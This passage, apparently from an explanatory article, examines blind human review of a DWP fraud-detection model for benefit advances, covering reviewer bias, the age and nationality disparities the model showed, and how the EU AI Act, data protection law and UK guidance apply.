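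Suppose 8% of flagged requests and 4% of randomly selected ones are fraudulent, so the model is twice as effective as random selection. Reviewers who know which requests the model flagged may treat any oddity in them as suspicious and refuse 4 honest requests in every 100 flagged. They may also rush through the random ones and catch only three quarters of the fraud. The refusal rates would then be 12% and 3%, and the model would appear four times as effective. Even a model no better than random selection could appear effective if reviewers believed its flags.

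The error could also pass into later versions, because DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past advances.

Refusals by reviewers who did not see the model's ratings helped DWP find a weakness in the model. The model flagged people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, yet reviewers refused a smaller share of the flagged requests from those groups. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers refused similar shares of the flagged requests from both. DWP decided to retrain the model. If reviewers had seen the ratings and followed them, they might have refused more of these requests and hidden the problem.

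DWP doesn't publish the proportion of random requests in the queue and withholds the number of requests it checks. If random requests are rare, experienced staff might guess that most referrals are suspicious. A refusal also isn't proof of fraud. Blind review removes one source of error from the comparison, but reviewers can still make ordinary mistakes.

### What the law expects reviewers to know

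Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The shop's fraud model is probably exempt, since the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

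The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the date Article 14 would start to apply to most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An organisation would need to check which date now applies to its system.

Blind review could comply with the rule even though a reviewer who never sees an output can't interpret or reverse it, because the duties concern whoever the organisation assigns to oversee the system. A supervisor could compare the scores with the reviewers' blind decisions and step in when the model goes wrong, while the scores stayed hidden from the reviewers. Judge-first review fits the Article more simply, because the same person judges the case and then sees the output before making a final decision.

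European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. EU regulators advise that a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Blind review meets this standard if the facts of the case are enough, but not if the score counts as relevant data. Where it does meet the standard, it may make the human role easier to prove. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, which a reviewer can't do if the organisation hides the score.

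In draft guidance, the UK regulator expects reviewers to be trained in the system's outputs and limitations, but DWP's record lists the required training as "N/A". DWP says that people make all the payment decisions and that no automated decision-making therefore takes place. The same record, however, compares delays with those for requests that are "approved automatically".

Blind reviewers can still learn about a model in general. DWP could tell its staff that a model selects some of the requests they receive, and train them in the kinds of mistakes it makes, without revealing which requests it has flagged.
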